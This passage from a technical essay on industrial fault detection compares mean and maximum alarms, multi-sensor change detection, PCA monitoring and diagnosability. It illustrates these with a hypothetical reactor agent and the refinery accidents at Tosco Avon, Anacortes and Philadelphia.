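Tukey's psychologist scores −0.43. Donoho and Jin compute the score at every cutoff up to some maximum, often 1/2, and keep the highest. They prove that for large n this detects any fault above the boundary, even if nobody knows in advance how many units are affected or how badly.

In a simulation from Donoho and Jin's later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), an average of 1,000 units in a million are shifted upward by two standard deviations. This moves the mean by only about two of its own standard deviations. But among a million healthy units, about 233 have readings more than 3.5 standard deviations high, and the shifted units add about 67, which is 4.4 times the standard deviation of that count. The highest scores with and without the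 shifted units were well separated.

The plain maximum is the better choice for the reactor, because the score is of little use for finding a single weak tube among a hundred. For samples of moderate size, Donoho and Jin recommend a modified score that skips p-values below 1/n, because the most extreme readings make the original score erratic. The weak tube's p-value is about one in a billion, so the modified score skips it, and one more high reading barely changes the score at other cutoffs. Donoho and Jin also warn that the samples needed close to the boundary can be enormous, and leave open how well the theory describes small samples.

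### When the average is the better alarm

Suppose the coolant warms by 2 °C and every tube warms with it. The mean also rises by 2 degrees, but its fluctuation is still s/√n, so the signal is 2 × √100 / 5 = 4 standard deviations. On any single thermometer, the signal is 0.4 standard deviations. The maximum also rises by about 2 degrees, which is roughly its normal fluctuation. Averaging multiplies the signal of a shared shift by √n and divides the signal of a fault in one unit by the same factor.

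Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, measured both effects with simulated data from 100 sensors. They set each detection rule to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 time steps, then shifted the readings of some sensors by one standard deviation and counted the steps until the rule raised an alarm. One rule used only the sensor with the strongest evidence of a change. Another added up the evidence for a change from all the sensors. A "mixture" rule also added up evidence, but it gave little weight to sensors with weak evidence, on the assumption that about 10% of sensors had changed.

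| Sensors affected | Maximum | Sum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 steps | 82.0 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 27.2 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The maximum and the sum are equally fast when five sensors are affected. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports a similar simulation with ten sensors, in which the maximum was faster when one or two sensors changed and the sum was faster when three or more did. The mixture rule is a good compromise, only about six steps slower than the maximum when one sensor is faulty and as fast as the sum when all of them shift. Xie and Siegmund also tried running two mixture rules side by side, one tuned to few affected sensors and one to many. With 400 sensors and one of them affected, this cut the delay from 23.3 steps to 17.8. An agent can likewise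 receive both a mean and a maximum.

Watching every unit multiplies false alarms. If each of the hundred tubes has its own alarm at three standard deviations, at least one goes off falsely in 12.6% of readings. With a reading every minute, that is about 180 false alarms a day, compared with two for a single alarm on the mean, and operators would soon ignore them. Raising each tube's threshold to 4.2 standard deviations brings the total back to two a day, and the weak tube, at six, is still well past it. The higher threshold therefore still catches severe faults, but it makes mild ones much harder to find.

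Services with little traffic have the same problem. In Google's example, a service receives ten requests an hour, so one failed request makes the hourly error rate 10% and uses 13.9% of the month's allowance of errors. Google suggests monitoring several related small services as one, which produces fewer false alarms, but concedes that the complete failure of one may then go unnoticed for a time. The risk is smaller if the services tend to fail together, for example because they share a database.

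A higher threshold does nothing about broken sensors. A thermometer stuck at 200 °C raises the mean by only 1.2 °C, but it sets the maximum to 200 °C and hides any hot tube below that temperature. If each thermometer fails this way once in three years, a plant with a hundred of them has a new false maximum every 11 days. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) proposes detection rules that tolerate a few corrupt sensors with a fairly small added delay, if there are many sensors and any real change reaches several of them. A weak tube with one thermometer doesn't meet that condition, so a reading of 110 °C could mean either a hot tube or a bad thermometer.

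## Detecting a fault and finding where it is

An agent that reads 110 °C on one thermometer can tell that something is wrong, but not which component is at fault. Engineers call the first task fault detection and the second fault isolation.

### Residuals and signatures

Diagnosis often begins with a model of the healthy plant, which predicts what each sensor should read given the current feed and coolant temperature. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is the residual. Residuals are never exactly zero because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so engineers count only residuals above a threshold as symptoms. They then compare the pattern of symptoms with a table of fault signatures, which lists the pattern that each known fault would produce.

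If every tube has a thermometer, the weak tube has a residual of 30 °C and the other 99 have residuals near zero. After the feed increase, the model predicts 90 °C for every tube. The weak tube's residual grows to 40 °C, while the residual of the mean grows only from 0.3 to 0.4 °C. The agent in the running example saw a difference of only 0.1 °C because it predicted the new reading by adding 10 °C to the last one, which the fault had already affected.

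*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes one way to choose the threshold, based on an acceptable false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1%, the threshold is the level that 1% of readings from a healthy plant exceed.

A fault is detectable if it changes at least one residual. Two faults are isolable from each other if their signatures differ by more than a scale factor, since the size of a fault is usually unknown. (With noisy data, the changes and differences must also be large enough to see.)

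If the agent has only the overall mean, it may detect a large enough fault but can never locate it, because a hot tube raises the mean by the same amount whichever of the hundred tubes it is.

### Row and column means

Now suppose the tubes are in a 10 by 10 grid and the agent gets the mean of each row and each column. If the tube in row 3, column 7 is 30 °C too hot, the means of row 3 and column 7 each rise by 3 °C and the other 18 stay the same. A fault in any other single tube would change a different pair of means, so the 20 means are enough to locate one faulty tube among 100.

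| Fault | Row means | Column means |
|---|---|---|
| One tube 30 °C too hot | one up by 3 °C | one up by 3 °C |
| Coolant 2 °C too warm | all up by 2 °C | all up by 2 °C |
| Two hot tubes in the same row | one up by 6 °C | two up by 3 °C |
| Two hot tubes in different rows and columns | two up by 3 °C | two up by 3 °C |

The last case is ambiguous. If the tube in row 8, column 2 also overheats by 30 degrees, the means for rows 3 and 8 and columns 2 and 7 are high. The hot tubes could be (3, 7) and (8, 2), or they could be (3, 2) and (8, 7). About 82% of all pairs have this problem. Four tubes that are each 15 degrees too hot, one at every crossing of those rows and columns, would also produce the same twenty numbers. If the agent knows that exactly two tubes are overheating, and by the same amount, ten more means taken along the grid's diagonals are always enough to identify the pair.

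The grid can also help to tell a hot tube from a bad thermometer, depending on where the means come from. If twenty separate instruments measure them, a hot tube raises one row mean and one column mean, while a faulty row instrument shifts only its own row's mean. But if software computes all the means from the same hundred thermometers, a thermometer stuck at 110 °C produces exactly the same pattern as a hot tube.

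The mean of a row or column still dilutes the fault. The weak tube's signal is 6 standard deviations on its own thermometer, 1.9 in the mean of its row or column, and 0.6 in the overall mean. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, the means of the tube's row and column both cross it in only about 2% of readings. Averaging ten successive readings brings the signal back to 6 standard deviations if their fluctuations are independent, but takes ten minutes at one reading a minute.

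Using fewer, larger groups dilutes the signal from a hot tube even more. For example, one could number the tubes in binary and, for each of the seven digits, average the tubes that have a 1 in that place. Those seven means could in principle locate any single hot tube, but each covers between 37 and 50 tubes, so the signal falls below one standard deviation.

### Two alarms from principal component analysis

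Many plants lack a model that can predict every sensor. Statistical monitoring instead learns the healthy pattern from past data, commonly by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA looks for the directions in which healthy readings vary most, each a weighted combination of sensors. It keeps the leading ones, called components, and from them it can approximately reconstruct all the original readings. Two statistics then serve as alarms:

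T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

Q = the sum of squared differences between the readings and their reconstruction

Here t₁ to tₐ are the new reading's positions along the components, and λ₁ to λₐ are the variances of healthy readings along them. T² is therefore large when the plant varies in its usual way but by more than usual. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes a large Q as a sign of events that break the correlations the model has learned.

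For example, two thermometers on neighbouring tubes might have a correlation of 0.95 between their healthy readings. When the readings are measured in standard deviations, their variance is 1.95 in the direction where both rise together and 0.05 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. PCA keeps the first direction. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the limits are 6.6 for T² and 0.33 for Q. If both thermometers read three standard deviations high, T² is 9.2 and Q is zero, so only the T² alarm goes off. If one reads one standard deviation high and the other reads one standard deviation low, T² is zero and Q is 2, so only the Q alarm goes off, even though neither thermometer would look unusual by itself.

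In the hundred-tube reactor, suppose that the coolant moves all the tube temperatures together and that they otherwise vary independently. The leading component is then a scaled version of the mean. If PCA keeps only that component, T² monitors the mean and Q is the sum of squared deviations from it. The weak tube raises Q, but Q is also an aggregate and is less sensitive than the maximum to a single hot tube.

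In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) use PCA to monitor a simulated plant in which language-model agents respond to faults. In one test, they made a reactor's pressure sensor read too low. Q rose first, because the pressure reading no longer matched the other measurements. T² responded strongly only about half an hour later, after the control system had acted on the false reading and changed how the plant was running.

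### Which faults stay hidden

The Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993, is a simulated chemical plant widely used to compare fault detectors. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 52 measured or controlled variables. The standard test records a sample every three minutes, with the plant running normally for the first 160 samples and with one of 21 faults for the next 800. The detection rate is the percentage of those 800 samples that set off an alarm.

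The table compares three detectors. The rates for ordinary PCA, using T² alone, come from *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021). *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (Chen and Jiang, 2025) gives the rates of both alarms for kernel PCA, a version that can follow curved relationships between variables. The last column shows a neural network that learns which variables influence which. It performed best overall of the eight methods in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026).

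| Fault | PCA, T² | Kernel PCA, T² / Q | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 14 | 95–100% | 95–100% / 94–100% | 96–100% |
| 17, 18 (unknown causes) | 81%, 89% | 96%, 90% / 88%, 89% | 98%, 92% |
| 4 (reactor cooling water temperature, step) | 50% | 100% / 56% | 100% |
| 5 (condenser cooling water temperature, step) | 28% | 28% / 31% | 100% |
| 10 (C feed temperature, random) | 36% | 50% / 69% | 88% |
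| 11 (reactor cooling water temperature, random) | 55% | 77% / 56% | 96% |
| 16 (unknown cause) | 20% | 30% / 62% | 91% |
| 19 (unknown cause) | 11% | 11% / 38% | 68% |
| 20 (unknown cause) | 36% | 61% / 57% | 81% |
| 21 (valve stuck in position) | 39% | 49% / 38% | 65% |
| **3 (D feed temperature, step)** | 3% | 4% / 3% | 18% |
| **9 (D feed temperature, random)** | 4% | 4% / 3% | 17% |
| **15 (condenser cooling water valve, sticking)** | 6% | 7% / 6% | 22% |

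Faults 3, 9 and 15 remain hard to detect even for the newest method, and when the detection rate is low, the detections may be largely false alarms. On fault 3, the graph network raised alarms in 18% of samples with the fault and 13% of samples without it. Another network in the same comparison raised alarms in 21% of samples before fault 9 began and 11% afterwards. The graph network did clearly better on faults 9 and 15. It raised alarms in 17% of samples with fault 9 and 5% without it, and in 22% of samples with fault 15 and 4.5% without it, but it still missed about four in five faulty samples.

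*Second-Order Component Analysis* attributes the difficulty to how little these faults change the mean or the variance of the measured variables. A control system can cause this by compensating for a fault and returning the temperatures and pressures it regulates to normal. Vyas and Mercangöz also monitor the controllers' outputs, because a controller that is working unusually hard may be the only visible symptom.

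Published averages can leave out these three faults. *Explainability* (2021) excludes faults 3, 9 and 15 and reports that PCA with 15 components detects 61.77% of faulty samples with T² and 74.72% with Q. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, also omit them from their results table. Their best detector predicts each variable from all the others with a separate linear model and checks the prediction errors. On fault 5 it classified 99.7% of samples correctly, compared with 16% for a version of PCA. They also trained a neural network that named the type of fault correctly 98.76% of the time. This is isolation with a signature table learned from examples, and it requires labelled recordings of every fault, which they say real pilot plants typically lack.

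Detecting the hard faults depends partly on how many false alarms one accepts. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) ran ten copies of a revised version of the plant side by side and introduced a small fault into one. It set each detector to give a false alarm about once every 20 readings, a rate few operators would tolerate. A PCA detector that watched only the retained components took 20 readings to raise an alarm, the same as with no fault. Three other methods needed 2 to 7 readings for faults 3 and 4, and 10 to 13 for fault 9. The paper attributes PCA's failure to its assumption of straight-line relationships. The lack of a Q alarm may also have contributed, since in a simpler test in the same paper, no method that watched only the retained components detected a shift outside them.

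Faults are probably harder to detect and locate in real plants than in the Tennessee Eastman data. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) points out that these data come from a deterministic model with added noise and are much more regular than real process data.

### Diagnosis before a forbidden action

A detection rate doesn't show whether an alarm will come in time. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) gives an exact way to ask this for systems that can be described as a sequence of events, such as valves opening and pumps starting. Some events appear in the log and others, including faults, do not. A type of fault is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, once n further events have followed the fault, every sequence of events consistent with the log contains a fault of that type.

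A program called a diagnoser checks diagnosability. After each logged event, it lists every state the system could be in and marks each one as normal or faulty. Diagnosability fails if the system can loop forever after a fault and produce the same log as a fault-free loop.

Suppose the log records when the reactor's feed goes up or down, but not when its coolant is blocked. The sequence "up, down, up, down" can continue forever with or without a blockage, so the fault is not diagnosable. If the plant also runs a reliable coolant test after every ten feed changes, the fault becomes diagnosable with a delay of at most ten changes, but the agent may raise the feed during that delay.

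Paoli and Lafortune (2005), in *Safe Diagnosability for Fault-Tolerant Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems*, also require the diagnosis to come before the system can complete any sequence on a list of forbidden ones. If "blockage, then feed up" is on the list, a test after every ten changes is not enough. Even a test just before each feed increase does not meet the definition, because a blockage could occur between the test and the increase. An interlock that physically stops the feed from rising without normal coolant flow would prevent that sequence. Alternatively, engineers could forbid only sequences that take time to do damage, such as running a blocked tube at the higher feed for a full minute, and test the coolant every half minute while the feed is high.

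Sampath and colleagues let the engineer decide which faults count as the same type. If blockages in all hundred tubes count as one type, the diagnoser only has to establish that some tube is blocked, but if each tube's blockage is a separate type, it has to identify which tube is blocked.

### The time left before harm

For physical processes, the same requirement means that the time to detect a fault, isolate it if necessary, choose an action and wait for it to take effect must be less than the time until harm. Vyas and Mercangöz report enough detail to estimate some of these times. Their monitor takes a sample every half minute and confirms a fault when T² or Q exceeds its limit three times in a row. They also ran the plant with each fault and no intervention to see when its protective system would shut it down.

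| Fault | Confirmed after | Shutdown after | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | 2.0 min | 6.9 min | 4.9 min |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 1.5 min | 13.2 min | 11.7 min |
| Hydrogen vent gradually loses capacity | 8.5 min | 167.8 min | 159 min |
| Pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low | 1.0 min | 187.5 min | 187 min |

The slowest fault to detect leaves more than two and a half hours before shutdown, while the pump failure leaves under five minutes despite quick detection. These margins are approximate, because the detection and shutdown times come from separate runs. They also overstate the time agents would have, because the simulation pauses while an agent decides. Time alone may not help, since in all four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they evaluated would have saved the run.

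Collecting evidence over time makes weak faults easier to detect but leaves less time to respond to them. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that combining PCA with a running sum of deviations can detect slowly developing faults, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

In the hundred-tube reactor, the agent's own action starts the clock. At the normal feed, the weak tube stays at 110 °C, below its limit, and the agent can take as long as it likes to find it. Once the feed goes up, the tube heads for 130 °C. If a healthy tube responds at a rate of 1 per minute, a tube with half the cooling responds at 0.5 per minute, and its temperature t minutes after the increase is

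130 − 20 × e^(−0.5t)

It passes 120 °C after 1.4 minutes. Ten-minute averages of the row and column means would reliably reveal the weak tube before the increase, but after the increase they would come far too late.

### When detection is enough

An agent can act on detection alone if one available action is safe under every fault that could explain the alarm. In the reactor, cutting the feed is safe whether the cause is a hot tube or warm coolant. Before raising the feed, the agent must rule out weak tubes. If one is weak, the agent doesn't need to know which, because any weak tube is a reason not to raise the feed.

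The safe action depends on the plant. In the one that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, the reaction and the incoming feed both absorb heat, so when the reactor's pressure first becomes dangerous, the protective system stops the heating but keeps the feed flowing. An agent that had learned to cut the feed whenever something seemed wrong would remove some of the cooling.

Repairing a fault usually requires knowing where it is. That plant has five pairs of pumps, each with one running and one in reserve, and starting the wrong reserve pump does not restore the lost flow. When the monitor first confirmed a fault, a rule-based program that compared symptoms with a fault catalogue ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano did so in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three had a true fault among their top three in every scenario, although several scenarios had more than one fault and finding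 any of them counted. Most wrong first choices came from confusing faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor.

Narrowing a fault to a few candidates is sometimes enough. If the row and column means leave two possible pairs of hot tubes, operators who can shut off individual tubes can shut off all four candidates, even though two are healthy. This works only if shutting off all four is itself safe.

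When no action is safe under all the remaining explanations, the agent can gather more evidence, wait or call a human. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating advice from industrial language models, counts these as valid responses and scores the diagnosis separately from the action. In its example, a model correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but relies on a suspect flow measurement, or acts after the process has crossed a safety limit. Waiting needs a deadline because the fault may be getting worse. Vyas and colleagues' system for handling faults in a chemical plant passes control to a separate safety system if the agents find no acceptable plan within a fixed time.

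## Refinery accidents in which a local condition was missed or misread

In the hundred-tube reactor, the agent reasons correctly but fails because it sees only the mean. Real operators see more than one number and can check the equipment in person. The official reports on three refinery accidents are detailed enough to compare what the instruments measured and what people concluded with what was happening where there was no measurement or people did not believe it. The operators reasoned correctly from their data in only one of the three accidents.

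### Tosco Avon, 1997

A hydrocracker breaks heavy oil into gasoline and other light fuels by reacting it with hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure. The reaction gives off heat, and at Tosco's Avon refinery in Martinez, California, its rate almost doubled with every 20 °F of warming. Each reactor in the hydrocracker's second stage held five stacked beds of catalyst. Oil and hydrogen flowed down through the beds, and cool hydrogen, called quench, entered between them to limit the temperature.

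The reactors normally ran at 650 to 690 °F. If any reactor temperature passed 800 °F (427 °C) or rose 50 °F above normal, written procedures required the operators to depressure the unit immediately by releasing its gases to a flare. This lowers the hydrogen pressure, which slows the reaction.

On the evening of 21 January 1997, a reactor overheated and its outlet pipe burst. The explosion killed an operator and injured 46 people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1998) reconstructed the minutes before the explosion from interviews, tests and the plant's temperature records.

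The reactor did not lack sensors. A year earlier, Tosco had installed 96 thermocouples in each one, but their readings went to separate displays:

- Strip charts in the control room drew the temperature at the centre of a bed's inlet or outlet.
- A computer called the data logger, also in the control room, showed 40 of the 96 temperatures and the bed averages. It displayed any temperature above 1,400 °F as 0.
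- A panel underneath the reactor showed the other 56 temperatures. Taking readings there required about 45 minutes.

In June 1996, Tosco's engineers concluded that the hottest points were among those that operators could read only at the panel. Operators had asked management to bring the panel's readings into the control room, but managers said this would cost too much and that the operators should "just live with it".

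The table shows some of the temperatures that the data logger saved, in °F.

| Time (p.m.) | Bed 4 outlet, one of five points | Bed 5 inlet | Bed 5 outlet, four points | Reactor outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:33:20 | 628 | 637 | 649, 646, 657, 646 | 641 |
| 7:34:00 | **823** | 721 | 649, 646, 657, 646 | 641 |
| 7:34:20 | 732 | **860** | 649, 646, 657, 646 | 641 |
| 7:36:00 | 637 | 633 | 650, 648, 624, 615 | 650 |
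| 7:38:00 | 637 | 661 | 717, **876**, 691, 674 | 685 |
| 7:38:20 | 637 | 661 | **1,256**, 0, 783, 706 | 702 |
| 7:39:20 | 637 | 648 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | **1,220** |

The trouble began when a hot spot formed in Bed 4, probably because oil and hydrogen were flowing through the bed unevenly. One outlet temperature jumped by almost 200 degrees in 40 seconds, while the other four shown in the control room stayed normal. The heat then reached the top of Bed 5. The quench valve there opened fully and automatically, and within two minutes both high readings had returned to normal.

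Those readings were accurate, but the danger had moved further down Bed 5, where the reaction was already running away. If the reaction rate doubles with every 20 °F, the 223-degree rise at the bed's inlet would make the reaction more than 2,000 times faster (EPA's figure is about 4,000). An operator closed the quench valve for a minute or two because he feared that the reactor would get too cold. EPA calculated that even a fully open valve would not have saved the bed, since cooling it to its normal temperature would have taken at least three times the maximum quench flow.

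### What the averages hid at Tosco

About 25 minutes before the hot spot appeared, the other four outlet temperatures in Bed 4 were between 630 and 633 °F. If those four had not changed when the fifth peaked at 823 °F, the mean of all five was about 670 °F, well within the normal range. Under one of Tosco's procedures, operators were to use the bed's average, not the individual points, to judge its maximum outlet temperature.

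A different average would have exposed the problem. Tosco also limited the average temperature rise across a bed to 40 degrees, and the rise across Bed 4 was briefly about 49 degrees. The alarm that sounded was based on temperatures at individual points.

At 7:38:20 the four readings at the bottom of Bed 5 were 1,256, 0, 783 and 706 °F. The 0 stood for a temperature above 1,400 °F, so the true mean was at least 1,036 °F. The plain mean of the four numbers is 686 °F, which is normal for the reactor. Nobody is known to have relied on this average, but a new monitoring system that Tosco had tried earlier that month had a similar fault. Technicians had not yet connected seven of the twelve thermocouples in each bundle, and the system counted the missing readings as zeros. With seven zeros included, five readings of 630 °F average 262.5 °F.

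Tosco took the new temperature system out of service on 20 January and went back to the data logger. By then, operators had seen more than half of the new system's readings drop to 0 from time to time. They had learned to treat a zero as an electronic fault, but on 21 January it indicated extreme heat.

### Why the operators did not depressure

The operators reported that temperatures on the data logger swung between 0, 1,200 and 650 °F. None of them knew what a zero meant, and one said they could not trust the figures. Other evidence seemed to point to a faulty instrument. The strip chart for Bed 4 looked normal because it followed only the centre of the bed. The flow of fresh hydrogen into the unit stopped, whereas operators expected a runaway reaction to consume more hydrogen. It stopped because the extreme heat was producing methane, which raised the pressure and shut off the supply.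 An analyser that could have revealed the methane lagged seven minutes behind. The data logger sounded only one alarm, probably because the alarm took two and a half minutes to reset.

The operators sent a colleague to read the panel under the reactor. His radio message was garbled, though one operator thought he heard "1250". The colleague was still near the panel when the pipe burst.

A faulty data logger would have explained the zeros and the swings, but not the high temperature at the top of Bed 5, which also appeared on a strip chart, where the pen went to the end of its scale at 800 °F. A different thermocouple had already shown a high temperature at the bottom of Bed 4, and a real hot spot moving with the flow would produce readings in that order. Investigators tested the thermocouples after the accident. Three gave no readings and had loose joints, which the fire had probably damaged.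 Among the rest, the largest error was 16 degrees too low.

Under the procedure, a temperature above 800 °F at any single point was enough to require depressurizing, so the operators did not need to settle the question first. The reading in Bed 4 met that condition at 7:34:00, a little over seven minutes before the explosion. The emergency system could lower the pressure by 300 pounds per square inch a minute, so it would have needed just over five minutes to remove all of the roughly 1,560 pounds per square inch. That left the operators about two minutes to decide, and they spent longer than that checking. Even a partial release would have slowed the reaction.

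Depressuring comes close to the kind of action an agent can take on detection alone, because it is the right response to a real hot spot, and if the reading is false, the main loss is production. *Seven minutes to failure* (Abhari and Tomlinson, 2023), an engineers' review of the accident, puts the return to normal production at about two days. Depressuring also carried some risk, since its use in 1992 had led to grass fires at the flare and a cloud of flammable vapour.

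The operators' experience also gave them reason not to depressure the reactor. Another of the unit's reactors had reached about 1,000 °F in March 1996 and 998 °F on 19 January 1997, two days before the explosion. Both times the crew cut off the oil, and the reactor cooled without depressuring. On 19 January they first sent someone to the panel to confirm the temperature. Checking before acting had worked, but at least in the March case, the temperatures took much longer to become dangerous than they did on the day of the explosion.

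The Tosco accident was only partly a problem of bad data. The displays were misleading, and the previous ten days made it understandable that the operators suspected a sensor fault. But the alarming readings were on the screen, and the required action was the same whether or not a sensor had failed. In the last minute or so, the operators noticed that the reactor's inlet had passed 800 °F, but they turned down the furnace and adjusted the quench instead of taking that action, so better data alone might not have saved the reactor.

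Tosco later installed controls that depressure the unit automatically, instead of leaving the decision to operators, if two temperatures pass 800 °F within ten minutes. The readings of 21 January would have met this condition at 7:34:20. The company also changed the display to show a temperature beyond the range as a row of asterisks and a broken thermocouple as 999, because the two had previously looked the same.

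### A hot spot taken for a broken thermocouple

A similar misjudgment preceded a 1970 explosion at Exxon's Bayway refinery in New Jersey that was felt across Staten Island. Abhari and Tomlinson report that, 17 days before the explosion, the hydrocracker developed a hot spot that exceeded the vessel's design temperature. Corrosion had already destroyed most of the reactor's temperature indicators, so the operators assumed the high reading came from another corroded thermocouple and kept running the unit normally until the reaction ran away. The explosion injured many people but killed nobody.

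Their inference may well have been the most likely explanation, but they were wrong to act on it as if it were certain. Suppose that nine out of ten strange readings on that reactor came from broken thermocouples. They would then be right to conclude that this one was probably broken, but there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the vessel was overheating. Running the reactor for another 17 days at those odds would be reckless, especially as there was plenty of time to replace a thermocouple or find another way to check.

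The evidence for this case is thin. Abhari and Tomlinson give it only a few sentences and note that very little about such accidents is public. Tosco may be the only catastrophic hydrocracker runaway with a public investigation.

### Anacortes, 1998: a cool wall around a hot core

On 25 November 1998, a fire killed six people at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The supervisor and operators had taken accurate temperature readings from the outside of a vessel and assumed they also applied to the inside. The fire is one of two accidents described in *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the industry.

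The fire started at a delayed coker, a unit that turns tar-like oil into lighter fuels. Hot oil fills a drum several storeys high and leaves a tarry mass. Operators cool the mass with steam and water until it hardens into coke, a solid like coal, then cut it up and remove it.

A storm cut off the refinery's electricity when one drum was about 7% full. Power returned after two hours, but steam took another ten hours, and in the meantime the oil in the inlet pipe began to solidify and blocked the usual route for steam. The supervisor didn't want to cool the drum with water because workers had done that with another partly filled drum in 1996, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended afterward that the refinery write a procedure for partly filled drums, but nobody completed one. The supervisor told the night shift to let the drum stand and cool.

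The next morning, the exposed part of the flange at the bottom of the drum felt cool. Sensors on the drum's outer surface, under the insulation, read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. The supervisor and operators concluded that the contents were not very hot and that they could open the drum after injecting some steam. They expected tar to drain out. They kept as few people nearby as possible and had the workers who removed the bolts wear breathing apparatus, in case the tar still contained toxic compounds. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, hot petroleum vapour escaped and burst into flames.

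Only the material next to the wall had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat kept breaking down the oil and created a pocket of hot, volatile oil under pressure. About 37 hours had passed since the power failure, but CSB states that a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool.

It is easy to underestimate how long a solid mass takes to cool by conduction, because the time grows roughly with the square of the depth. If the outer 10 centimetres cool in a day, heat from 50 centimetres down takes about 25 days to escape. For most of that time, a sensor on the wall is a poor guide to the temperature of the core.

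In a normal cycle, injected steam opens passages through the tar, and cooling water later flows through them, so a cool wall is probably a fair sign that the inside has cooled too. This drum had received no steam by the normal route and had no such passages. The power failure that interrupted the cycle had also made the wall temperature a less reliable guide to the temperature inside, much as a loss of cooling invalidated the formulas for the two tubes.

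Unlike the agent with the mean temperature, the people at Anacortes had enough information to know better. They knew that the drum's contents had gone in hot, that no water had reached them, and roughly how long ago the power had failed. An engineer could have estimated the core's temperature from those facts, but none attended the morning meeting. No emergency forced a quick decision. A thermometer in the core or an hour of calculation might have prevented the deaths. Every reading was right, but a cool wall was not enough to conclude that the drum was safe.

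The bulletin's other accident is closer to a case of correct reasoning from a misleading reading. In October 1998, a reactor at the CONDEA Vista detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore was clogged with sludge. A chemist and an engineer recommended dissolving the sludge with water, although the two substances react and give off heat. After the water was added, the temperature displayed in the control room rose by 5 to 10 °C and levelled off, and the chemist and engineer went home. But the sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it did not show the reactor's temperature. Anyone who thought it did would reasonably have concluded that the reaction had settled.

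This mistake was only one cause of the explosion. During the night, an operator injected steam continuously because a supervisor had misunderstood an instruction meant to call for one short burst. The steam reacted with the residue, and the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

### Philadelphia, 2019: the elbow without a measuring point

A unit at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery made a gasoline component using hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic and slowly corrodes steel. At 4:00 a.m. on 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow in the unit burst, releasing a cloud of propane and acid that ignited two minutes later. A vessel then exploded and threw a fragment of about 17 tonnes across the Schuylkill River. Five workers and a firefighter suffered minor injuries, damage was estimated at $750 million, and within days the company announced that the refinery would close.

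Just before the rupture, the control room operator had raised the feed to a column connected to that pipe, from 73 to 78 and then to 80 barrels an hour. The elbow failed about three seconds after the last increase. According to CSB's final investigation report, *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022), raising the feed was a routine operation and the records show no abnormal conditions before the rupture. CSB does not name the feed increase as a cause, and such a thin elbow would probably have failed soon anyway.

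Engineers divide a refinery's piping into circuits, which are groups of sections made of the same material, exposed to similar conditions and expected to deteriorate in the same way. Inspectors measure the wall thickness at selected points in each circuit. When Gulf Oil, the refinery's owner in 1973, set up this programme, its inspection group assumed that corrosion would thin the piping uniformly, so it chose a few representative points. Later owners added more. The circuit containing the elbow that failed had 41 points in 2002 and 141 by 2019, but none was on that elbow.

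The latest measurements at those points "did not indicate thin pipe", according to an interim account from October 2019, CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2019). The refinery's limit for replacing this piping was 0.180 inch. After the fire, investigators found that the elbow's thinnest spot measured 0.012 inch (0.011 in the final report), about half the thickness of a credit card.

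All the piping in the table started at 0.322 inch, around 1973.

| Component | Nickel and copper in the steel | Wall thickness after the fire (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow that burst | 2.58% | 0.113 on average, 0.011 at the thinnest spot |
| Neighbouring elbow | 0.03% | 0.306 |
| Pipe section | 0.02% | 0.307 |
| Another pipe section | 0.02% | 0.287 |

The four components carried the same fluid for about 46 years. If the elbow lost metal at a steady rate at its thinnest spot, it passed the replacement limit around 1994 and stayed in service for another 25 years. The neighbouring elbow, at its own rate, would have taken about 400 years to reach the same limit.

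### Sampling locations as a form of aggregation

Measuring selected points is a form of aggregation, because each measurement also stands for nearby components that nobody measures. It can hide a bad component more completely than an average does. The mean thickness of the four components in the table is 0.253 inch, which looks safe, but the damaged elbow at least lowers that mean a little. Because the elbow had no measuring point, it could thin from 0.3 inch to 0.01 inch without changing any number in the inspection database.

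Unlike heat, which spreads between the reactor's tubes, thinning does not spread between pipe components, so a measurement on one does not reveal damage to the next. The only basis for judging the elbow by its neighbours was the assumption that they were made of similar steel and would corrode alike.

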